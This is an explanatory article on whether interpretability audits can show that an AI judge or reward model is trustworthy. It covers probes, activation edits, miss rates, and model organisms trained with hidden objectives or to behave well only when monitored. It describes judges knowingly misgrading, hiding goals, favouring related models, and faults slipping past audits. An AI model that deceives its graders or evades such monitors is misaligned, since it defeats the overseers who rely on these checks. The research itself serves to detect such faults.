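# Interpretability audits as evidence that an AI model is fit to serve as a judge

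## What an AI judge is and what an audit of its internals looks at

An AI judge is an AI model that grades or compares the outputs of other AI models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judges now help decide which answers a model learns from, which model ranks first, and which test results a safety researcher reads.

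An interpretability audit of a judge examines the numbers that the model computes between reading an answer and reporting a grade. Auditors hope to use these numbers to detect faults that can't be seen in the grades. The two most important faults here are having a hidden objective, meaning a goal that shapes the judge's behaviour and that it does not admit to, and knowingly giving wrong grades. The strength of a clean audit as evidence depends on what the tools can detect, which is easier to see with a small example of grading.

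### A shirt, two answers and a verdict

Suppose the question is what a shirt cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to 40 dollars. Answer A is a single line that gives 50 dollars, since 40 is 80% of 50. Answer B is friendly and well formatted, and uses four numbered steps to add 20% of 40 to 40 and get 48 dollars.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called LLMBar, built largely from pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it but has a more appealing style.

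A generative judge is a language model that receives a question, two answers and instructions as one text. Typical instructions, such as those in *TrustJudge* (2025), are to compare the answers impartially, ignore their order and length, explain briefly, then print one letter for the better answer or for a tie. The judge writes its explanation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and ends with the letter, which is its verdict. Other judges grade one answer at a time or compare answers with a reference solution.

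Before producing the letter, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so its verdict also comes in degrees, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how developers turn this probability into a reward for training another model. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative judges are clearly better at ranking answers than judges that output a number, but bring only marginal gains when developers use their probabilities as scores.

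A reward model usually takes a question with one answer and returns only a number. If answer A gets 1.3 and answer B gets 2.1, B is judged the better answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training method, which starts with pairs of answers in which people or automated checks have marked one as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains the model until the chosen answers tend to get the higher numbers. *RightDiff* (2026) points out that the score comes with no explanation.

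Papers differ on whether a judge is a kind of reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the prompted judge as the most common kind of generative reward model, while Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, treat judges and reward models as distinct but converging. For the question of trust, "judge" can cover both, and "verdict" can mean the grade or preference either one produces.

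### Where judges work

AI judges are used most heavily in training. A model produces answers, a judge called a reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single bad score does little harm, but a consistent preference is reinforced over the whole run and ends up in the new model, where nobody may think to trace it back to the judge. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers while a system is running, where a bad score affects only one answer to one user.

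Leaderboards also use AI judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an automatic ranking in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. A judge that wrongly prefers B would rank models that write like B higher, which would give developers who follow the leaderboard a reason to build more such models.

Some AI judges act as safety filters that read a request or a draft answer and decide whether it goes through. A wrong decision lets a harmful answer out or blocks a harmless one, and a person who learns what influences the filter's decisions can manipulate them.

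Judges also score audits of other models, so an audit of a judge may itself depend on a judge. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one model puts a target model through simulated scenarios and a judge scores the transcripts on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Researchers filter by those scores and read what stands out, so a deceptive transcript with a low score will probably go unread. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Research on auditing tools also relies on judges. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an investigating agent submits ten guesses about a target's hidden behaviour, and a language model decides whether any of them is right.

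### Four faults that produce the same wrong grade

If the judge names B, the simplest explanation is that it is unable to calculate the percentages and so cannot see that 48 is wrong. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. They argue that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly will also struggle to tell its own correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Surface bias is a different fault, in which the judge favours B because B is longer or came second. Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by swapping the order of two similar answers, and GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those models are old, and *When Can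 You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen judges and found a strong length bias in cheap ones and none in frontier ones, which is a reason to test each judge separately.

Knowing misgrading means that the judge reports a grade which contradicts its own assessment of the answer. Somewhere in its computation it has registered that 48 is wrong, and it prints B anyway. Two recent papers describe something that looks close to this:

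- In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge of students' mathematics sometimes names the student's key error and still awards too many points.
- In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an automated reviewer of research artifacts correctly flagged one kind of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, yet its scores did not fall as far as the rubric prescribed.

Neither case fully settles the question. A lenient marker who sees an error and thinks it minor contradicts the rubric, but perhaps not their own opinion of the work. *RealMath-Eval* attributes the problem to how the judge converts findings into points.

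The fourth fault is a hidden objective. Suppose training has left the judge with a goal of promoting one company's models, B came from that company, and the judge denies any such preference when asked. A hidden objective and knowing misgrading can each occur without the other, so an audit that rules out one has not ruled out the other. If training taught the judge to represent that company's answers as better, its internal assessment and its verdict agree, and both are wrong. A judge might also misgrade knowingly because of something in the prompt, with no standing goal. *Context Over Content* (2026) studies a situation of this kind by examining whether a judge changes its verdicts when told their consequences for the model under evaluation.

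In real cases, a judge's fault is not known in advance. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but Zheng and colleagues thought the data were too limited to establish self-preference. Anthropic later found slight evidence that some Petri judges favour models from their own family. Even a reliable measure of this favouritism would not show whether the judge prefers familiar phrasing, which is a surface bias, or has a goal of making related models look good.

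### What agreement with human labels leaves open

The standard way to check a judge, described for question answering in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), is to collect its verdicts, compare them with human judgments, and aggregate the results over a dataset. On the shirt question, all four faulty judges lose the same point. Over a large test set, their errors might fall in different places (the weak judge's on hard questions, the length-biased judge's wherever the longer answer is worse), but the total score would not show where.

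The labels can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that people who grade difficult answers under time pressure may pick the longer or more plausible one, and Zeng and colleagues cite a dataset on which human annotators agreed only 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If the labellers preferred B, the length-biased judge gains a point and the sound judge loses one. Judges fine-tuned on such labels inherit their biases, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that no amount of comparison data can separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation without an added assumption or a different design.

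Two judges that agree equally well with humans are not necessarily interchangeable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two essay graders that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1000 on the same essays. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models at the time, higher scores on the leading benchmark were associated with worse results after training.

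Further behavioural tests narrow down the possible explanations and take little effort. Swapping the answers reveals any position bias, and shortening B while keeping its mistake may reveal a length bias. Asking the judge the shirt question by itself shows whether it can do the sum, but this last test is less decisive. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misgraded when shown two answers, apparently because the answers misled it. So a judge that can compute 50 and still names B might be confused by B's confident steps or might be misgrading knowingly, and the verdict is B either way. The judge's written explanation might help distinguish the two if it could be relied on to reflect what produced the verdict.

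A hidden objective is even harder to catch by counting errors. A judge that favours one company's answers can score perfectly on a test set that contains none of them. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic says models can often work this out from artificial details in the setup.

### What an auditor can look at inside

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can save every layer's list at the position just before our judge prints A or B. An auditor with black-box access has only the model's inputs and outputs. The middle layers are often a sensible place to look. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) locates a compact judging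 mechanism in the middle and later layers, with further pathways that carry its result to the output token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the judge's activations. To build one, an auditor runs the judge on a few hundred answer pairs for which a person has already identified the better answer, saves the activations, and trains the classifier to predict the better answer from them. The auditor then applies the probe to the shirt pair. If the probe predicts "A" while the judge outputs "B", the judge's activations contained the information needed for the right verdict.

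A successful probe does not show that the judge knew the right answer. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a preference can be decoded from the activations, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the judge used that preference when it decided. A probe tests only the first, and it may have detected something that merely accompanies the right answer, such as brevity.

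Evidence of influence comes from causal intervention, in which an auditor edits the judge's activations as it runs and checks whether the verdict changes. The auditor can push the activations along a chosen direction (steering), remove a direction (ablation), or copy in activations from a different run (patching). If removing the direction that tracks length changes the verdict from B to A, then length contributed to the verdict. The third claim, about what the judge used, can stay open even after probes and interventions have both succeeded, and Mukherjee and Sitaram leave it open for their own judges. Accusing a judge of knowingly misgrading seems to require something like that third claim.

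A probe tests for a property the auditor has already chosen. Auditors who don't know what to test for can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary and leaves out whatever it fails to reproduce. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and people or language models name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. On the shirt pair, the active features might include ones for percentages, numbered steps and arithmetic mistakes. A feature for one company's name would be a reason to look further if it were active during a question about shirts.

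Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to make reward models and many generative judges, but it can also introduce faults. If the examples favor answers like B, the judge learns to favor them too. An auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can search for what changed, sometimes with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

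All of these tools need testing on a judge with a known fault. The faults of ordinary judges are not known in advance, so researchers make model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular fault. For example, one could fine-tune a sound judge to favour answers from an invented company, train it to deny this, and give it to an auditor who has not heard about the company. Sheshadri and colleagues took a similar approach with chat assistants, producing 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and were trained not to confess. With enough models of this kind, one can measure an audit's miss rate, the share of faulty models that it passes.

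## What an audit result can and cannot establish

Auditors who report a fault in a judge rely on a claim about what its activations mean, and that claim can be wrong. If they find no fault, they rely instead on a claim about how often the audit would miss one that was there, which can also be wrong.

### Decodability, influence and use

Suppose an auditor examines the judge that named B on the shirt question and finds a direction in its activations that tracks which answer is correct. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate claims about decodability, influence and use. The auditor can test decodability with a probe and influence with an edit, but use concerns what the judge relied on without any edit.

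Other papers define "use" differently. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, defines a classifier as using a variable if its output distribution changes when someone sets the variable to a different value. Mukherjee and Sitaram would call that only influence, so it's worth checking how a paper defines "use" when it reports that a model uses a feature.

A probe can decode information that has no influence on a model's output. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a shorter one. Because the list gets shorter, there are many directions v for which Wv = 0, and adding any amount of v to the longer list leaves the layer's output unchanged. If our judge records "48 is wrong" only along such a direction, a probe can read it perfectly, but no edit along that direction will change the verdict. *Understanding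 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in a vision model that counts objects. Probes could read the count from certain positions in the final layer, but copying in activations from another image at those positions no longer changed the model's answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also drive a model's answers. They instructed a chat model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, they listed the features that weigh most in an existing truth probe and those to which the model's answer is most sensitive. The two lists shared only about 12% of their features.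 Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did. An auditor who judged a repair by rerunning the probe would therefore have rated removing the probe-only features as more effective, although it changed fewer answers.

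It is harder to see how a direction can influence the verdict without the judge using it. Suppose our judge really goes by numbered steps. The auditor shortens B, which happens to remove the steps, and the judge now prints A. The auditor suspects length and looks at two numbers in one layer:

- The first number tracks B's length, and nothing later in the network reads it. It is −1 for the original B and 1 for the short one.
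- The second number could flip the verdict, but it is 0 in both runs.

The activations are (−1, 0) in the original run and (1, 0) in the short one. The auditor copies the short run's value into the original run along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. This gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the verdict flips to A. Length has no effect on this judge's verdicts, but the flip makes it look as if the auditor has found where length drives them. If the auditor had copied both numbers, the result would have been (1, 0) and the verdict would have stayed at B.

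Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this illusion and demonstrate it in a language model that had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Editing one direction in one layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8%. A partial edit that has a larger effect than the full one is a warning sign, but probably not proof of an illusion. A direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the full replacement, and other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

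*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether a model uses a component by stating what operation the component is supposed to perform and then deriving predictions, including predictions about what should stay the same. If length drives our judge's verdicts, removing the length direction should change verdicts on pairs of unequal length and leave the others mostly unchanged. A change in behavior is not enough to establish use, as the paper's comparison with neuroscience shows. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops normal singing because it disrupts other circuits downstream, but a bird that permanently loses the region recovers its song.

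Similarly, when Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features from a model, 86 of its answers on a batch of 800 statements switched from true to false and only 4 switched the other way. The edit changed the model's answers, but it didn't make the model more accurate or uncover hidden honest answers.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that a probe can improve on a judge's verdicts whether or not the judge used the information the probe reads. Accusing a judge of knowingly misgrading requires more evidence, because if nothing later in the network uses the direction for "48 is wrong", it seems a stretch to call that direction the judge's own assessment. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer. In their study of 64 evaluator models, how early an edit could change a judge's verdict was almost unrelated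 to how much a probe improved on its verdicts (a correlation of 0.06).

### Finding a fault and finding none

An audit can show that a judge is faulty by confirming a single fault. If a probe suggests that the judge favours a certain company, the auditor can put that company's name on the worse answer and check whether the judge then prefers it. Anyone can repeat this test without trusting the probe. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that findings from a model's internals will probably need this kind of support before they convince people. It also warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. An auditor who searched a million prompts to find one bad verdict should therefore report the size of the search.

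A clean audit gives nobody a test to repeat. Its value depends on how often the audit would have come back clean if the judge had been faulty. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the judge has the fault in question. Let m be the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(fault | clean) = p·m / (p·m + (1−p)·(1−a))

The numerator is the share of judges that are faulty and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass at all. Suppose there are 1,000 judges, with p = 10%, m = 20% and a = 0. Then 100 judges are faulty and 20 of them pass, as do all 900 sound judges. So 20 of the 920 judges that pass are faulty, or about 2.2%, which is less than a quarter of the 10% risk before the audit.

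Now let m be 80%. This time 80 faulty judges pass, and 80 out of 980 is about 8.2%. The risk has hardly moved from 10%, and yet the audit report could read exactly the same in both cases. Other starting points, still with no false alarms, give:

| Probability of a fault before the audit | After a clean audit that misses 20% | After a clean audit that misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
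| 10% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 44.4% |

False alarms have little effect on the reliability of a clean result. If the audit that misses 20% of faulty judges also flags 10% of sound ones, the chance that a judge with a clean result is faulty rises from 2.2% to 2.4%. False alarms have a much larger effect on the reliability of a flag. The audit now flags 80 faulty judges and 90 sound ones, so a flagged judge is slightly more likely to be sound than faulty, and the follow-up test is needed to determine which it is.

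Nobody has a good way to measure the prior, p. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a pessimistic case in which 90% of the models a developer might train are misaligned and the test is wrong about 10% of models of either kind. A model that passes still has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, then passing raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%.

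According to the same post, the formula works if a developer discards each model that fails and trains another from a different idea. It probably doesn't work if the developer penalizes failing the test during training, because a small change to the weights may be enough to make a misaligned model pass while it stays misaligned. In the pessimistic case, the risk would then return to 90%. The post acknowledges that this is an intuition about how training behaves and that no theorem guarantees it. For judges, it suggests that fine-tuning the judge until the auditor's probe stops flagging it probably removes most of the probe's value as evidence.

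Auditing twice helps if the audits miss different judges. If two independent audits each miss 20% of faulty judges, only 4 of the 100 faulty judges pass both, and the risk that a passing judge is faulty falls to about 0.4%. If both audits miss the same 20 judges, the risk stays at 2.2%. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer are likely to miss mostly the same judges.

### Four sources of false reassurance

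A clean audit can lead people to trust a faulty judge. This false reassurance can arise because the tool cannot detect the fault, the auditor does not recognise it, the test inputs never trigger it, or researchers validated the method on easier faults.

Tools can fail even when the auditor applies them to the right part of the network. In the object-counting model, patching some positions in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A probe that does no better than chance therefore doesn't show that the activations are irrelevant. Ablation can also miss relevant components. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), so the judge may have been using a head even if removing it appears to change nothing.

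Auditors sometimes miss evidence that their tools have shown them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Some of their tools produced accurate hints about a planted behaviour when tested alone, but did little to help the AI agent that ran the audits. The agent used the tools too rarely, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to turn what it saw into the right hypothesis. On the shirt question, the feature for a company's name might appear in a list of fifty active features, and a hurried auditor could easily take it for noise.

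The choice of test inputs limits white-box audits as much as black-box ones, because auditors can only examine activations on the text they run. The sparse autoencoder tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study used 50 generic prompts, but some of the planted behaviours appear only in particular contexts. A backdoor is the extreme case. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post on measuring the sensitivity of such tests, notes that evaluation inputs by construction do not contain the trigger.

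More realistic tests can make a low rate of bad behaviour harder to interpret. When Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri more realistic, several models took less unprompted initiative. Its researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among mundane material. A drop in bad behaviour for that reason is not evidence that a model is better.

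Validating an audit on easier faults leads people to believe that it misses fewer faults than it does, without changing how many it misses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a model that had learned its hidden behaviour from documents describing it was easier to audit than one that had learned from demonstrations, and that more effective training against confessing made audits harder still. A miss rate measured on the easier models would therefore understate the miss rate on the harder ones.

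Josh Clymer's *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that some of this bias is unavoidable. Researchers confirm that a model organism is faulty by catching it misbehaving, so it is easier to catch than the models researchers worry about. Clymer's group built models that behaved well when a line in the prompt indicated monitoring and worse when it didn't. Two white-box detectors did well in some settings and close to chance in others, and Clymer considers his models too simplified for the results to carry over even to current frontier models. He still thinks such testbeds are useful if they are diverse enough, just as a vaccine trial is more informative with thousands of varied people than with one person who resembles the patient.

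### Why the miss rate needs known faults

To compute an audit's miss rate, a researcher needs to know from another source which models are faulty. Sound judges and faulty ones the audit missed get the same result, so auditing more ordinary judges doesn't help. Researchers can instead plant the faults themselves, which *Calibrating alignment evals* compares to mutation testing in software, where engineers insert bugs on purpose and count how many their tests catch. The post also suggests varying the strength of the fault, for example from a model that flatters the user 5% of the time to one that does so 50% of the time, and plotting how often the audit detects it. This gives a curve for each kind of fault, and a single miss rate corresponds to one point on that curve.

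Planting a fault in a judge to test an auditor works best when the judge's behaviour shows whether the fault is there. If researchers fine-tune a judge to favour an invented company, they can check its verdicts before they hand it to the auditor. Knowing misgrading is harder to confirm, because it also depends on whether the judge registers that its verdict is wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that we do not yet have them for strategic deception. A model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears may register that the answer is wrong, but it may instead have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or learned to respond without assessing the answer at all. The same possibilities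 apply to a judge trained to print B on cue, so if researchers label its verdicts "knowingly wrong" without checking, any miss rate they compute may be for a different fault.

Fine-tuning can implant a false belief as well as a behaviour, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers then have to check whether the model holds the belief, using much the same methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes that check harder, because the model no longer states it. They see some promise in beliefs that have measurable effects even when the model doesn't state them. For example, a model can learn to believe that the user is a woman and never say so, while the belief still affects its answers.

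## Experiments that compare a judge's internal signals with its verdict

To test whether a judge's activations contain information that its verdicts don't reflect, researchers can train a probe to predict the right verdict from those activations, then check whether the probe is right more often than the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram call this difference in accuracy the internal–output gap. They measured it on 14 datasets for 64 open-weight evaluators (models whose weights are available to researchers): a main panel of 50 generative judges, plus nine reward models and five very large judges.

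### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

The main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, whose answer pairs are misleading in the same way as the shirt question. The 50 judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram then showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. Agreement fell to 45.6%.

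Removing position bias lowered the judges' scores. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50%, so position bias had been pulling the scores towards 50%. Without it, the judges' preference for longer answers had more effect on their scores, and on this benchmark the longer answer is usually the wrong one.

For each judge, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe to predict human labels from the activations at the position where the judge gives its verdict. On pairs not used to train them, the probes matched the human labels 84.6% of the time.

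A probe can do this well without detecting anything like an assessment of quality. Suppose the judge's activations record that B is longer, and the judge counts this in B's favour. A probe trained on a benchmark where shorter answers usually win will learn to count the same signal against B, and it will get the shirt question right. A rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark without using any activations. So the 84.6% figure is very weak evidence that the probe detects an assessment of quality, unless the experiment controls for length.

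### Removing length and other surface features

Mukherjee and Sitaram described each pair by nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from these features, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on what was left. These probes reached 68.6%. To check how much a probe can gain from chance patterns, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, which reached 50.7%. The probes trained on real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 judges.

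Another control changed the test pairs instead of the activations. On a subset balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdicts scored 48.2%. The two controls work quite differently, so their agreement makes about 68% a much more believable measure than 84.6% of how much information about quality the judges' activations contain.

The figure is still rough. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, subtract surface features in the same way and point out that nonlinear or unmeasured cues can remain afterward. The subtraction can also remove real information about quality if that information correlates with length.

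The 50 judges may not be independent cases, because many share a base model or a developer. Mukherjee and Sitaram grouped them into 21 families and resampled whole families instead of single judges. A probe's average gain over the verdict across eight benchmarks fell only from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points.

### Where the gap appears

The gap varies a lot between benchmarks, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found a simple way to predict its size. Their surface-confound score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. Computing it requires some labelled pairs but no access to the judge. A score near 50% means length does not help predict which answer people preferred.

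| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
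| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the score and the probe's gain over the raw verdict was 0.90. This is a small sample, but only about 0.5% of the 40,320 possible orderings would give a correlation that strong. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run equally well.

The row for JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues' benchmark of hard questions, is the most relevant to whether judges knowingly misgrade. If the judges had internally represented which answer was correct but reported the other one, a probe should have had a good chance of detecting this here. The probes did no better than the verdicts, and both were barely above chance. Most of these judges probably could not identify the correct answer, although a small linear probe might have missed a signal.

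Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that grade a single answer against a rubric, using two datasets of human grades in Indian languages. They predicted that a probe would bring no gain, because a judge that sees only one answer cannot favour the longer or earlier of two. The results matched this prediction. However, the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human grades in either dataset (−0.006 and 0.013), and each dataset supplied only 80 human grades. The judges may have been unable to grade these answers at all, in which case a probe would have had nothing to recover in any format.

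Other researchers have found gains on single answers. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined a judge's score probabilities across its layers, without training a probe, and the combined scores correlated better with human scores than the final layer's did. They also cite *Reference-free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), in which probes helped where the judge's output probabilities were miscalibrated, meaning they did not match how often the judge was right.

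Mukherjee and Sitaram don't consider these results a contradiction, because the tasks and methods differ in several ways. They think reading a judge's internals helps when the error enters at the output stage, for example through length bias or miscalibration. This seems reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same single-answer tasks with judges that can do those tasks.

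### Editing activations to find where the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on the activations of 41 judges. They ran each pair in both orders, copied the activations at the verdict position from one run into the other, and checked whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at ten depths. In the median judge, the copy first changed most verdicts about 58% of the way through the network. Applying the model's own output step to earlier layers didn't give the final verdict until 91% of the way through. Between those two points, the layers seem to hold the information that decides the verdict in a form that later layers can use but the output step can't decode. The 58% figure is approximate because it comes from 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

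Position bias depends partly on a small number of attention heads. Removing the heads that contributed most reduced the bias by 33–54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also cut the bias roughly in half on others.

Length bias was easier to remove. Each judge had a direction in its activations that tracked length, and deleting it changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Yet agreement with the human labels did not improve. If length bias had been all that kept a sound assessment from determining the verdict, removing it should have improved the verdicts. The information that the probes read may therefore have had little influence on the verdicts even before the deletion.

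These experiments also showed that an auditor who uses only direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, could easily trace a bias to the wrong part of the judge. The method ranks a model's components by how much each one adds directly to the output, but about 82% of the biased effect reached the output indirectly, through other components. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking that Mukherjee and Sitaram got by disabling components and measuring the change.

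*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* independently supports the idea that judges lose information on the way to the output. It starts from the observation that judges contradict themselves when the answer format changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

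The researchers took the components involved in both formats and copied their activations from a run with a top rating into a run that would normally end in a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the verdict positive in at least 99% of cases on several tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but in only 0.7% on a task with three possible labels. The paper attributes the failures to the stage that turns a judgment into a label, but acknowledges that the judgment itself might depend on the format in those cases. If it does, an auditor would have no single internal assessment to compare with the verdict.

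### Choosing which answers a person should check

Gulati and Wunder asked whether a probe would be better than the judge at choosing which answers people should check, if a developer could afford human checks on only 5% of a model's answers. They used three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved maths problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and then judged whether its own answers were correct.

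The judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no". The probe read the activations of 32 attention heads at the same position. Each method flagged the 5% of answers it scored lowest.

The probe found a larger share of the errors than the judge's score did in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where about 80 of 1,319 answers were wrong. Each method flagged 66 answers, of which about 39 were wrong for the probe and about 21 for the judge's score.

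The smallest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, where there was little room for a larger one. Since 27% of its answers were wrong, checking 5% of all its answers could reveal at most about 18.5% of the errors. Using the judge's score to choose which answers to check revealed 15.7% of the errors, and using the probe revealed 17.0%.

Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gulati and Wunder show how this relates to a review budget. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, and R(m) is the share of errors found by checking a fraction m of all answers, then:

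∫₀¹ R(m) dm = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC

The left side is the average of R over every review budget from 0% to 100%, so AUROC gives as much weight to an 80% review as to a 5% review. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5's own score had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858, a difference that could be chance), but at 5% review the probe found 40.2% of the errors and Qwen2.5's score found 30.8%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, as Gulati and Wunder acknowledge. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the judge's score used none. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only outputs.

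The same concern applies to Mukherjee and Sitaram's gap, since some of what looks like hidden knowledge may be the benefit of having labels. In one of their comparisons, training a probe on 256 human labels raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, but lightly fine-tuning the judge on the same labels raised it to 72.4%. With 3,349 labels and a different judge, the probe beat a full fine-tune by 75.3% to 65.9%, though they had not tuned the training settings.

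### Probes under changed conditions

Gulati and Wunder next trained each probe on one maths dataset and tested it on the other. AUROC was between 0.040 and 0.270 lower than for probes trained on the target dataset. In five of six cases, the transferred probes did worse than the judge's own score, which needed no training. The MATH runs also used lower numerical precision and allowed longer replies, so it's unclear which change caused the drop.

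Removing surface features can make a probe more credible on one dataset, but it made some of the losses on other datasets worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on MATH, while the probe with surface features removed had 0.448, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the regression learns how length relates to activations on one dataset. If the relation is different on the next dataset, the auditor subtracts the wrong amount and adds a new error.

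Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe fitted on LLMBar lost 29 percentage points when they applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, and one fitted on several datasets together gained only about 3 points on a new dataset.

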